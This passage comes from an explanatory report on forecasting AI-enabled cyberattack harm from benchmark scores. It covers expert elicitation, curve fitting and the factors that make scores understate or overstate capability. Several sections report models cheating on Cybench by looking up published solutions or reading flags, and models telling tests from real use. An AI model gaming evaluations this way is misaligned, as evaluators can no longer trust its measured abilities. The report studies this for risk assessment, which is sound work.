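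SaferAI told its simulated experts to assume that it was June 2025, even when the model was far beyond anything then available. Their answers therefore describe an advanced model facing mid-2025 defences. Another approach is to fix the date of the harm. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028. The question should also say when the model reaches the score. Swift Centre's forecasters pointed out that a model might reach 30% on 25 August, leaving less than a week for it to affect the year's attacks.

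Experts have much less evidence to link to a particular date when the question is about biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that the barriers to an attack can change, and that experts must reason about attacks that have never happened, whereas cybersecurity panels can draw on decades of incident data.

Jackson and colleagues describe a more lasting solution, which is to make defences a separate node. In the invented case, modellers would store both success rates, 45% against old defences and 25% against new ones, and each year update only the share of companies with each kind. This would mean more work for the experts. Each expert made 50 estimates for the ransomware model, and two states of defence would double that number. Every further condition would multiply it again. The baseline would also still need updating, which Jackson and colleagues expect to get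 harder as AI becomes a routine part of attacks and fewer attacks without it are left to measure. Modellers may then have to run trials with recruited participants to measure what attackers can do without AI.

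## Probabilities at selected scores and the curve between them

Experts have time to consider only a handful of test results, but a new model can score anywhere on the scale. The modeller has to choose which scores to ask about, then estimate the probabilities for scores between and above those. The malware pilot of March 2025 is a good example because Murray and colleagues published their experts' answers.

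### The malware pilot

In the pilot's scenario, a criminal group sends deceptive emails to staff at a large US company in the S&P 500. Once inside, the group installs malware, spreads through the network, and steals data or money or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the probability that the group succeeds in developing and deploying malware, given that it has gained access. Murray and colleagues picked this step because it depends on coding, which several benchmarks measure. They told the experts that the baseline was 25%, a figure professional forecasters had produced for a separate study.

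The team invited twenty people, of whom eleven accepted and nine attended a two-hour online workshop. The team split them into two groups, keeping colleagues from the same organisation apart. The experts spent 15 minutes on each of the five Cybench tasks: seven and a half to read a description and write down an estimate, five to discuss it within their group, and two and a half to revise. The fastest human teams had needed up to five and a half hours for these tasks, so the experts had little time to understand what they were judging. One found the fourth task very impressive but admitted to not following every stage of it. Another suspected that the fifth looked hard mainly because they were weak in Java.

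Two experts left after the first hour, and the team dropped the answers of two others who had misread the question. The published estimates come from seven people on the first two tasks but only five on the last three, with three in group A and two in group B. These are the revised estimates, in per cent:

| What the AI model has to do | First solve time | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
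| It Has Begun: find data hidden in a malicious script | 7 min | 28, 29, 28, 28 | 25.5, 30, 25.5 | 27.7 |
| Network Tools: exploit a memory error in a program | 42 min | 45, 41, 35, 45 | 27, 28, 28 | 35.6 |
| Unbreakable: get a command past Python restrictions | 123 min | 40, 32, 45 | 30, 30 | 35.4 |
| Just Another Pickle Jail: break out of a locked-down Python environment | 244 min | 60, 55, 60 | 33, 33 | 48.2 |
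| Frog WAF: get past a web firewall and run commands | 330 min | 70, 70, 75 | 38, 38 | 58.2 |

Murray and colleagues summarise the results as a 30% to 35% success rate with the models of the time, and 40% to 65% with a model that saturates Cybench. A joint US and UK government test had found that models such as OpenAI's o1 reliably solved most tasks with first solve times of up to 32 minutes. A straight line between the table's first two averages gives 33% at 32 minutes, which fits the lower range.

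The upper range is harder to defend. It depends on Frog WAF, but Cybench has four harder tasks, so a model at that level hasn't strictly saturated the benchmark. None of the five experts gave an answer between 40% and 65% for Frog WAF; two said 38%, and three said 70% or more.

### Why the groups disagreed

Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard problems would supply what they lack. It also thought the harder tasks were close to real malware work. Group B thought each task was an isolated puzzle, while working malware involves many connected problems. It added that few criminals know how to set up a language model effectively. One member doubted they could solve the fourth task themselves within four hours, but still put the criminals' chances at only 33% because building tools around a model is hard.

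Group B's point about set-up concerns the criminals' skills rather than the model's, and could quickly become outdated if developers sell agents that need no expert configuration. Its point about isolated puzzles is more durable, because it applies even if models score higher on the same puzzles.

For Frog WAF, group A's average implies an uplift of 47 percentage points and group B's an uplift of 13. Expected damage is calculated by multiplying the values for each step of an attack, so with the other nodes unchanged it would rise by 187% on group A's figures and by 52% on group B's. The disagreement also affects where a capability threshold would be set. In the earlier invented case, the regulator could accept a malware success rate of up to 31.25%. If straight lines connect each group's averages, group A's line reaches that limit at a first solve time of about 15 minutes and group B's at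 about 173 minutes.

The five experts probably represent something closer to two independent opinions, because they discussed every task within their groups and never across them. On the last task, one member of group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think more about whether a challenge resembles a real network and less about how hard it is. The overall average also depends on which experts stayed. Giving the two groups equal weight would lower the Frog WAF figure from 58.2% to 54.8%. The true uplift could be smaller than group B's cautious estimates, although Murray and colleagues suggest treating them as a conservative lower bound.

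Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the exercise with language models playing the experts, in panels of five. They calculate that the two human groups differed by 16.6 points on average. Their GPT-5.1 panel differed from group A by an average of 5.0 points, and their Claude Opus 4.1 panel, which generally gave higher estimates, by 12.8. The panels may be close to group A's estimates only because language models also infer danger from difficulty. On Unbreakable, the two panels answered 51% and 61%, far above either human group, although some of the human experts had suspected that its long solve time overstated its difficulty. Deciding which human group was nearer the truth would require comparing their estimates with measured results.

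### Fitting a curve

Murray and colleagues used Bayesian interpolation to turn the answers into a continuous score-to-harm curve. In this method, the modeller chooses a family of curves and states how plausible each one is before looking at the answers. The fit then raises the plausibility of curves that pass close to the answers and lowers that of the rest. There are too many curves to check one by one, so a program uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to draw a large sample in which curves appear roughly in proportion to their updated plausibility. The estimate for 180 minutes is the average height of the sampled curves at that point, and their spread shows the uncertainty.

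The fit gives less weight to tasks on which experts disagree more. That makes sense if disagreement is random error, but here it would make the curve most precise where AI makes the least difference. The answers have a standard deviation of 1.7 points at 7 minutes and 18.6 points at 330 minutes. Under the simplest such weighting, which divides by the squared standard error, the 7-minute average would count about 170 times as much as the 330-minute one.

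At 330 minutes, the experts' estimates fall into two groups rather than scattering randomly around one value, and the single curve passes between the groups. Fitting a separate curve for each expert would keep the groups visible. The team's later simulation similarly keeps them separate by using one expert's numbers at a time. Murray and colleagues say they drew the pilot's curve to show the general trend, not to provide precise estimates at each solve time.

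### Interpolating between two anchors

A modeller can also interpolate by hand. Suppose a new AI model can solve tasks with first solve times of up to 180 minutes. The nearest score anchors are at 123 minutes, where the average probability is 35.4%, and 244 minutes, where it is 48.2%.

Interpolating linearly in minutes, a score of 180 minutes is 57 minutes above the lower anchor. The anchors are 121 minutes apart, so the score is 47.1% of the way between them. The estimated probability is 35.4 + 0.471 × 12.8, or 41.4%.

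On a logarithmic scale, the distance from one hour to two equals the distance from two to four. On this scale the model, at 180 minutes, is ln(180/123) ÷ ln(244/123), or 55.6%, of the way from 123 to 244 minutes, which gives a probability of 42.5%.

The interpolation can also be done in log-odds, the natural logarithm of an event's probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The two averages become −0.60 and −0.07. With log minutes still on the other axis, the point 55.6% of the way from the first to the second is −0.31, which converts back to a probability of 42.4%.

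The three results differ by about one percentage point, far less than the disagreement between the experts. The choice of scale matters more when the anchors are far apart. Suppose the team had asked only about the easiest and hardest tasks, for which the five experts who finished gave average estimates of 27.0% and 58.2%. For Unbreakable, a straight line in minutes would then have predicted 38.2%, fairly close to the 35.4% they gave, while a straight line in log minutes would have predicted 50.2%.

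This is surprising, because log minutes look like the natural scale for Cybench. Zhang and colleagues describe its difficulty as rising roughly log-linearly, so each step up the list multiplies the solve time by a similar factor. But the experts could see the solve times and may have responded to the raw number of minutes. A modeller choosing a scale can easily run this check by hiding the middle anchors and seeing which scale predicts them best.

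### Extrapolating beyond the top anchor

Cybench's longest task, Robust CBC, took the fastest team 24 hours and 54 minutes (1,494 minutes). To estimate the probability for a model that can solve it, the modeller must extend the curve far beyond Frog WAF. The table extends each line through the last two anchors and also shows the result of using the nearest lower anchor.

| Method | 180 min | 600 min | 1,494 min |
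|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in minutes | 41.4% | 89.6% | 193.5% |
| Straight line in log minutes | 42.5% | 78.0% | 108.2% |
| Log-odds against log minutes | 42.4% | 75.6% | 91.3% |
| Nearest anchor below | 35.4% | 58.2% | 58.2% |

Two of the methods give impossible probabilities for Robust CBC. The log-odds method can't give a probability above 100%, but its result of 91.3% depends heavily on which anchors set the slope. The anchors at 123 and 330 minutes give 85%, and those at 7 and 330 minutes give 70%. Calculating separately from each group's last two averages gives 98% for group A and 65% for group B.

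The curve may not even keep rising. Robust CBC requires several advanced insights into cryptography, and Murray and colleagues left out everything above 330 minutes because those tasks were less relevant to malware. A model that progressed from Frog WAF to Robust CBC might help a malware writer much more or hardly at all, and we can't determine which from a formula fitted to the easier tasks. It is safer to ask experts about harder results before any model achieves them than to extrapolate the curve.

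### Steps or a smooth curve

In the later cyber report, Murray and colleagues round down to the nearest anchor rather than interpolate, which produces a step function. Their methodology allows for a later stage in which modellers interpolate and extrapolate to construct an explicit function.

Rounding down understates the risk wherever risk rises with capability. At 180 minutes, it gives 35.4% instead of about 42%. In the earlier invented case, where expected annual damage is $32 million times the malware success rate, this lowers the damage estimate from $13.6 million to $11.3 million. Rounding down also makes the probability jump at each selected score, so a model at 243 minutes gets 35.4% while one at 244 minutes gets 48.2%.

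On the other hand, the staircase uses only values that experts were asked about, and real risk may itself rise in jumps. In the workshop on ransomware, estimates for getting into a company's systems were flat for the easier tasks, jumped, then levelled off. The experts said this was because the later tasks involve exploiting the kinds of flaw that let attackers in. Estimates for running malicious code rose fairly smoothly. Estimates for the last technical step, MITRE's "Impact", stayed flat at first and then climbed steeply, so no single smooth formula would suit all three steps.

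A modeller can report bounds instead of choosing a shape for the curve. If the probability never falls as the score rises, the average at 180 minutes must lie between 35.4% and 48.2%. Above Frog WAF, the same assumption implies only that the probability is between 58.2% and 100%.

### Does a higher score always mean more risk?

Those bounds assume that the probability never falls as the score rises (monotonicity). This is reasonable if a higher-scoring model can do everything a lower-scoring model can and nothing else in the world changes. The curve could slope downwards on the evidential reading of the question, where a high score also suggests that defences have improved.

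The pilot's answers break the rule. Lorenz and Fritz describe the estimates as increasing with every task, but group A's average fell from 41.5% for Network Tools to 39% for Unbreakable. One expert went from 45% to 40%, explaining that Unbreakable was more tedious than creative and that a model able to solve it might not manage more useful tasks. The lower estimate is sensible if that model might fail at Network Tools. The pilot's question specified only that the task was the hardest the model could solve, not that the model could also solve the easier ones.

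Several methods can remove such a dip. Replacing an expert's two conflicting answers with their average turns 45% and 40% into 42.5% for both tasks. Carrying the higher answer forward makes both 45%. Averaging for everyone who broke the rule raises the overall figure for Unbreakable from 35.4% to 36.2%, and carrying forward raises it to 37.0%.

Modellers can also require from the start that the curve never dips. In *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks*, an older paper that went online in 2013, Druzdzel proposes accepting whatever experts are willing to state, including inequalities such as "at least as likely as". The method treats each statement as a constraint and calculates a distribution over the values that satisfy them all. But it is better to ask the expert about a dip before removing it, because it may be a mistake or evidence that the tasks are in the wrong order.

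### The effect of asking in ascending order

The experts considered the tasks from easiest to hardest, and some said afterwards that they had felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. Group B's answers are what such a habit would produce. One member's estimates went 25.5%, 27%, 30%, 33%, 38%, and another's went 25.5%, 28%, 30%, 33%, 38%. They are also what one would expect if each task really implied a little more help for criminals, and the pilot has no way to separate these explanations. The stated baseline may have pulled in the opposite direction, since people who are given a starting number tend to stay near it. (Psychologists call this anchoring, which has nothing to do with score anchors.)

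In the cyber report, the human experts saw all the task descriptions together, and their answers implied a total risk that rose with task difficulty on both benchmarks. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one. Murray and colleagues suggest that seeing all the tasks at once may have led the humans to give rising estimates. They also consider that the simulated experts may have responded to how relevant each task was, or may have judged difficulty better than the team did in its ranking.

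Giving each expert the tasks in a different random order would spread any such effect evenly across the tasks if there were enough experts, but five is too few. Asking each expert about only one task would remove the effect, but differences between experts would then look like differences between tasks. If group A had answered only for Unbreakable and group B only for Frog WAF, the averages would have been 39% and 38%, and a far more capable model would have appeared to offer no extra help.

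Simulated experts allow a cleaner test because, as Lorenz and Fritz point out, a language model can answer each question in a fresh session, with no memory of its earlier answers. In their version of the malware exercise, they kept the memory to match the human workshop, so the same bias may be present.

### Where to place the anchors

In the ranking of 42 Cybench tasks that Murray and colleagues later published, the pilot's five tasks are numbers 7, 17, 31, 36 and 37. The average estimate barely changed over the 14 places from Network Tools to Unbreakable, but rose by ten points over the single place from Just Another Pickle Jail to Frog WAF. The pilot's top two anchors are adjacent in the ranking, while the 13 tasks between Network Tools and Unbreakable have no anchor.

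The regular spacing the team adopted for its later studies is a sensible start when nobody knows where the curve bends. After one round of estimates, a modeller can do better by adding an anchor between the neighbouring scores whose answers differ most, because the bounds are widest there. In the pilot, this would be between 123 and 244 minutes.

A modeller with a particular decision in mind should add a question near the decision threshold instead. The pilot's average crosses the hypothetical regulator's limit of 31.25% between 7 and 42 minutes. Linear interpolation puts the crossing at 23 minutes, or at 16 if task length is measured in log minutes. One more question, about a task of about 20 minutes, would help that regulator more than any refinement at the top of the curve.

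### Filling in a table from a few answers

Modellers in other fields face the same shortage of answers. The SaferAI attack models are Bayesian networks, diagrams of nodes that depend on one another. Each node can have a conditional probability table, with one row for every combination of values of the things it depends on. If a node depends on two five-level benchmarks, its table has 25 rows, one for each of the combinations mentioned earlier.

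*Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (2025) lists several methods that start from a few anchor rows. Some interpolate directly between the rows, as in the 180-minute example. Others fit a probability distribution to each anchor row and interpolate its parameters, which preserves the experts' uncertainty as well as their best guesses. A third group uses a weighted combination of the values of the nodes that the answer depends on.

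Some methods elicit probabilities only for the extreme cases. *Modifiable Combining Functions*, another older paper posted online in 2013, describes how to fill in a table for two pieces of evidence from its four corners, where each piece is definitely true or definitely false. In the corners of the earlier example, the malware works 45% of the time against old defences and 25% against new ones if the group has a model that solves puzzle X, and 30% and 20% if it doesn't. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the group has such a model and, independently, half of companies have the new defences. Weighting the four corners by their probabilities gives a 33% chance that the malware works.

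This averaging is sound when the modeller is unsure which corner applies, but less sound for a model whose ability lies between two levels. If a model is equally likely to be weak or strong, its expected success rate is the average of the two rates. But a model of intermediate ability may do no better than the weak one if the attack needs a skill that only the strong one has. Interpolating between score anchors always carries this risk.

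The modeller could handle two benchmarks at once with the weighting method in the 2004 paper *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*. The expert gives probabilities only for compatible combinations, those in which the two scores normally go together, and assigns each benchmark a weight. Suppose the expert gives 48% for a model at level 4 on Cybench with the usual accompanying BountyBench score, and 36% for a model at level 2 on BountyBench with its usual Cybench score. If the weights are 0.7 for Cybench and 0.3 for BountyBench, a model with the unusual combination of level 4 on Cybench and level 2 on BountyBench gets 44.4%. With five levels on each benchmark, the expert gives ten probabilities and two weights instead of 25 probabilities.

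According to *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support* (2026), the choice of method depends on which interactions the table has to represent, not only on how few answers the method needs. For example, a weighted average of 48% and 36% can't fall below 36%. But if an attack step requires both abilities, a model that is good at puzzles but poor at finding real bugs might succeed less often than that. For such steps, experts have to estimate the probabilities for the unusual combinations directly.

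## When the measured score understates what a model can do

The score-to-harm curve gives a probability for any score, but the score itself may be wrong, and it is usually too low. A model may fail a task because the testers gave it poor tools, stopped it too soon, let it submit only one answer or left its safeguards on, and an attacker could change any of these. A risk model should use the AI model's true ability, meaning the result it would achieve with the scaffold, budget and access attackers could realistically have. A test result is a lower bound on this ability unless the model cheated or the answers were in its training data.

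### How testing conditions change a score

The scaffold alone can make a difference of ten points or more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. Papers often present much smaller gains, of two to four points, as real advances. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 study with a much wider gap on a related benchmark, where Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% with low capability elicitation and 62.2% with high.

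*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a new scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score. This is a problem for SaferAI's method, which converts a percentage score into the hardest task a model can solve by assuming that models solve the easiest tasks first.

Testers also limit how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model can read and write during a task. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the effect on AISI's own capture-the-flag tasks. When the limit rose from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the length of task that the best models could complete with an 80% success rate rose from about two hours to about 14, measured by how long a human expert takes. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight limit cuts them off first. The malware pilot's experts also gave their highest probabilities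 at these longer tasks.

Attackers could easily pay for the extra tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs at the 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average, and the most expensive cost under $60. The ransomware group in SaferAI's model, with around $1 million, could afford thousands of these runs.

How much a higher token limit helps depends on the test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual. Scores rose by an average of 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, but by only 0.3 points on SWE-bench Pro, where the usual limit was already high. Evaluators can check whether a limit was high enough by plotting the score against the tokens used. If the score is still rising at the limit, the model could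 have done better with more tokens. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, scores were still rising at 50 million tokens for all ten models tested.

Cybench scores depend on the budget too. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, let Claude Opus 4.8 spend up to $2.10 on each attempt at a challenge, and it succeeded 74.4% of the time. Counting only the successes that cost $0.80 or less would have lowered its score to 55.6%. The same limit would have lowered GPT-5.5's score by 2.6 points, because it solved most challenges cheaply.

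Letting models answer more than once raised scores by 6.4 to 17.3 points on the five benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues tested this. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when models were told after each answer whether it was right, and 9.3 points when they weren't. Attackers often get this feedback automatically, because an exploit either gives them access to the system or fails.

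Refusals can make a model score far below what it can do. Kassianik and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol three times on each of 39 Cybench challenges. It succeeded in 9.4% of the 117 runs, and all 106 failures were refusals. The same model scored 87.2% after their account passed an OpenAI verification check. The check may not explain the whole change, because the runs were also done on different dates and a smaller model in the same family scored slightly worse after verification. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117 of its runs and scored zero.

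SaferAI's estimates should use scores that refusals haven't lowered, because the experts assumed that safeguards wouldn't hinder the attackers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results of this kind, from tests run with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. A modeller who wants to include safeguards should add them as a separate node. Reducing the estimate for safeguards when refusals have already lowered the score would count the safeguards twice.

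Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

### The two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

A score can also be too low because the testers had an earlier version of the model. Developers save versions, called checkpoints, during training, and outside testers often receive one before the final model is ready. This happened with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic considered the model so capable at hacking that the company first offered it to selected organisations to help them secure their software.

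AISI tested two checkpoints on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network, and Cooling Tower is an attack on an industrial control system. The results for the early checkpoint come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and those for the April checkpoint from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

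| | Mythos Preview, early | Mythos Preview, April | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Completed Cooling Tower | Never | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |

On these results, the early checkpoint looks no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and some commentators concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, found some merit in this criticism of the early checkpoint, but the selected organisations had received the April checkpoint. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and placed the April checkpoint about seven months ahead of the trend, compared with two to three months for GPT-5.5. Several of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models were also too easy to show a difference between them.

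The Last Ones alone is weak evidence of a difference between the checkpoints. If the nine successes were distributed at random among the twenty attempts, the early checkpoint would get three or fewer in its ten attempts about 18% of the time. Cooling Tower and Epoch AI's index make the case much stronger, although the index's 90% interval for the April checkpoint is wide, at three to 13 months.

The April checkpoint was a different and more capable model, so better testing of the early checkpoint wouldn't have solved this problem. Evaluators therefore need to record which checkpoint they tested and repeat at least the most important tests on the one that people will use. The early result probably also understated what the early checkpoint could do, since its performance on the ranges was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

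### Averaging over possible ability levels

A modeller who thinks a score may be too low doesn't have to guess a single corrected score. The probability of harm can be averaged over the levels of ability the model might really have:

P(harm | score) = sum over all ability levels of P(harm | ability level) × P(ability level | score)

The formula weights the probability of harm at each level of true ability by how likely that level is, given the score. It assumes that the score provides no further information about harm once the true ability is known. That assumption could fail if, for example, a widely reported score attracted criminals to the model.

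Suppose testing puts a new model at the level of Unbreakable, the pilot's 123-minute task, but there is a 30% chance that the model could solve Just Another Pickle Jail. The experts' average estimate of the probability that the malware works was 35.4% for the first task and 48.2% for the second. The combined probability is then 0.7 × 35.4% + 0.3 × 48.2%, or 39.2%. In the earlier hypothetical example, this raises expected annual damage from $11.3 million to $12.6 million.

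The 30% depends on how good the testing was and on what the modeller believed beforehand. Suppose the two levels seemed equally likely before the test, so that of every 14 models, seven are at each level. All seven at the lower level get the lower score, but weak testing also gives it to three of the seven at the higher level. So three of the ten models with the lower score are really at the higher level. If more thorough testing missed only one higher-level model in ten, the 30% would fall to 9%, and the probability of harm would fall to 36.6%.

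It is important to average the probabilities rather than the scores, because rounding an average score down can remove the adjustment. The average score here is about 159 minutes. A modeller who rounded it down to the nearest score anchor, as SaferAI does, would be back at 123 minutes and 35.4%.

A similar problem arises when several nodes depend on the same test. If the model is better than its score suggests, it is better at all of those nodes. If six nodes each rise from 35.4% to 48.2% between the two levels, setting each node to 39.2% and multiplying gives a total 1.9 times as high as at the lower level. The correct method is to calculate the total at each level and then average the two, which gives 2.6 times. SaferAI's simulation could do this by drawing one ability level at the start of each run and using it throughout.

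### Counting the same allowance twice

The formula works only if the experts haven't already allowed for under-elicitation in their answers. An expert might reason that criminals would build a better scaffold than the testers did, and raise their estimate. If the modeller then averages over higher ability levels, they count the same possibility twice.

In the example, suppose the experts privately allow for a 30% chance that attackers will get the model to the next level up. For Unbreakable, they say 39.2% instead of 35.4%. For Just Another Pickle Jail, they say 51.2% instead of 48.2%, because the next task up is Frog WAF, at 58.2%. Applying the formula to these answers gives 42.8%, which almost doubles the allowance from 3.8 points to 7.4 without any new information.

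The mistake can also lower an estimate. Group B in the pilot gave low estimates partly because its members thought few criminals could set up a language model well. If the modeller also defines true ability by what criminals could get the model to do, the criminals' lack of skill is counted twice. Getting more out of a model doesn't always take skill, however. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study of AISI's two cyber ranges, found that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical sophistication from the person running the model.

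The modeller should decide in advance who will account for attackers getting more from the model than the test did, and say so in the question. One option is to describe the test conditions and let the experts judge how much more attackers would get, in which case the modeller shouldn't adjust the score as well. The other is to tell the experts to assume that attackers get the same performance as the question describes, and the modeller then estimates separately how far that performance might exceed the test result. The second option is usually better because the modeller can update this estimate when a better scaffold appears, without reconvening the experts, and because people who know how criminals work may know little about testing AI models.

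### Scores that are too high

A score overstates ability if the model already knew the answers or found them during the test. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, distinguishes these two kinds of contamination. In training data contamination, the model learned from text that included the benchmark. In solution contamination, it obtains information during the test that it wasn't supposed to have. CAISI caught models searching the web for published solutions to Cybench challenges, and once found that it had accidentally left an answer in a file the models could open.

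The amount of cheating varies greatly with the set-up and what counts as cheating. CAISI found that models had solved a challenge by cheating in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found a far higher rate when they ran 22 models on 23 Cybench challenges with web search and no instruction against cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten challenges, eight of them with signs of cheating.

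GPT-5.4 might have been able to solve more than two, since a model that looks up an answer might also have been able to work it out. When Kouremetis and colleagues told the models not to read the flag directly or search for the solution, GPT-5.4 solved nine challenges cleanly. Claude Opus 4.8 went from eight clean solves to 20, one more than its original total with cheating. With the strictest instruction, the average clean rate across all 22 models was 34.4%, which suggests that cheating had inflated the average score by about seven points rather than 15. Counting every suspicious success as a failure can therefore overcorrect an inflated score.

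Sometimes the result depends heavily on how evaluators score runs in which the model broke the rules. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. Counting those runs as failures gave 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't regard any of these estimates as a robust measurement.

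Training data contamination is harder to catch because the model needn't do anything suspicious during the test. One way to check for it is to withhold the information needed to solve the tasks. Kassianik and colleagues gave six models the questions from a public 2017 security exercise, but no tools and none of the computer logs that contain the answers. Three models still earned 50% to 55% of the points, while the other three earned 13% to 18%. The high scorers may have memorised the answers, though they could also have earned some of the points by guessing well.

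Tuning a model heavily for a particular test, through training or a scaffold that suits the test's format, can also inflate its score. From the score alone, this looks the same as good capability elicitation. New tasks that test the same skills in a different format can help distinguish the two, because real ability should carry over.

The averaging formula also works for inflated scores. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the model is really at Unbreakable's level, a 30% chance that it can solve Just Another Pickle Jail, and a 10% chance that it is only at the level of It Has Begun, where the average estimate was 27.7%. The probability of harm is then 38.5%. The possible inflation makes little difference here because under-elicitation is more likely and would change the estimate more.

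### Comparing the remedies

A fixed protocol uses the same scaffold, token limit and number of attempts for every model. AISI keeps its limit at 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress over time, and accepts that this understates what models can do. Score anchors need a fixed protocol, but the same limit understates newer models' abilities more because they make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI estimates that the trend in task length is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

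A developer could add a stated safety margin, for example by treating every model as if it had reached the next score anchor. A model at Unbreakable's level would then get 48.2%. Such a rule is easy to check and hard for a company to adjust after seeing the results. The margin is hard to choose, though, because extra tokens added 0.3 points on one benchmark and refusals may have hidden almost 78 on another. AISI's increase from two hours to 14 would suggest dividing thresholds by seven. The pilot's average curve reaches the hypothetical regulator's limit at about 23 minutes, so that threshold would fall to about three minutes. This is easier than the pilot's easiest task, so the rule would catch almost any current model.

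Using a distribution over the score, as in the averaging formula, avoids treating every model as the worst case. It also separates what the modeller believes from how cautious the decision-maker wants to be, whereas a margin combines the two. But the weights are open to dispute, and a company could choose ones that suit it. Testing some models under both weak and strong conditions would provide evidence for setting the weights. AISI is also working on ways to predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs, which would make this testing less expensive.

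None of these replaces retesting. A released model can become more useful to attackers without changing, because someone builds a better scaffold or because tokens get cheaper. Retesting measures the improvement directly, but it may come too late if the developer has published the model's weights and can't withdraw them. The original estimate therefore has to allow for scaffolds that don't exist yet. A practical arrangement is to test every model under the fixed protocol, rerun the hardest tasks with the best available scaffold and a much larger budget, and use the difference to set the weights used in the estimate. Evaluators would repeat the second test whenever a new scaffold substantially raised existing models' scores.

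## Estimating a whole attack model from two benchmarks

The malware pilot produced a curve for one step of one attack. A dollar estimate requires a curve for every node that AI could change. Murray and colleagues have collected these curves from human experts for only one of their nine attack models, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. That model took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's LessWrong post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*.

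### What the attackers achieve without AI

The attackers in the model are groups of about ten people who break in through a flaw in a company's public-facing software. They steal data as well as encrypting it, so they can also threaten to publish it. The table gives the team's baseline for nine of the ten nodes that the experts later adjusted, leaving out the victim's cost of recovery.

| Node | Baseline |
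|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 (range 1 to 40) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (range 75 to 500) |
| Getting in | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Spreading through the network | 65% |
| Encrypting the data | 80% |
| Victim pays | About 30% |
| Ransom | About $100,000 |

The probabilities for the five technical steps multiply to 10.9%. A few other steps, such as moving the stolen data out, have baselines of 85% or more, so the team didn't ask the experts about them. The team puts the overall chance of technical success at about 10%. Ten groups each making 200 attempts a year would therefore succeed about 200 times. If 30% of the victims paid $100,000 each, the groups would collect $6 million, and all 200 victims would also have recovery costs.

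Even the number of groups comes from a chain of estimates. The team started with about 700 groups and individuals who use ransomware supplied by larger gangs. It assumed that 200 of them are ten-person groups, 40% of those groups attack companies of this size, 40% of those attackers both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through software flaws. That leaves about nine groups, which the team rounded to ten. The second 40% is doubtful because several of the team's other sources found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, though some of those cases may not have involved encryption. Raising that 40% to 90% would give 21 groups and about twice the damage.

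The team set the number of attempts at 200, based on three figures of 150 from the hours a group can work, 350 from records of past successes, and 400 from how often a group needs to get paid to stay motivated. The last two figures assume a 10% success rate, so an error in that rate would partly cancel out. If the true rate were 20%, the same record of successes would imply 175 attempts instead of 350.

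### One score, many nodes

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to supply 200 numbers per round, four for each of 50 estimates (ten nodes at five score levels), plus written reasons. Superforecasters (generalist forecasters with a record of accurate predictions) led the online workshop between the two rounds.

For each attack step, the experts estimated a probability of this form:

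P(this step succeeds | the previous step succeeded, benchmark score)

For example, if a group has gained administrator rights and has an AI model that can solve a certain Cybench task, how likely is the group to spread through the network? Strictly, the probability should be conditional on success at every earlier step, not only the one just before. Conditioning on only the previous step gives the same answer if a group must complete all the earlier steps to reach it. Real attackers may take the steps in a different order or repeat some of them, so this shortcut is only approximately right.

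Entering a benchmark score changes several nodes at once. The BountyBench score determines the number of groups, the number of attempts and the first three technical steps, and the Cybench score determines the rest. If higher scores on both benchmarks raised all nine numbers in the table by 10%, ransom income would rise by 136%, since 1.1⁹ is 2.36.

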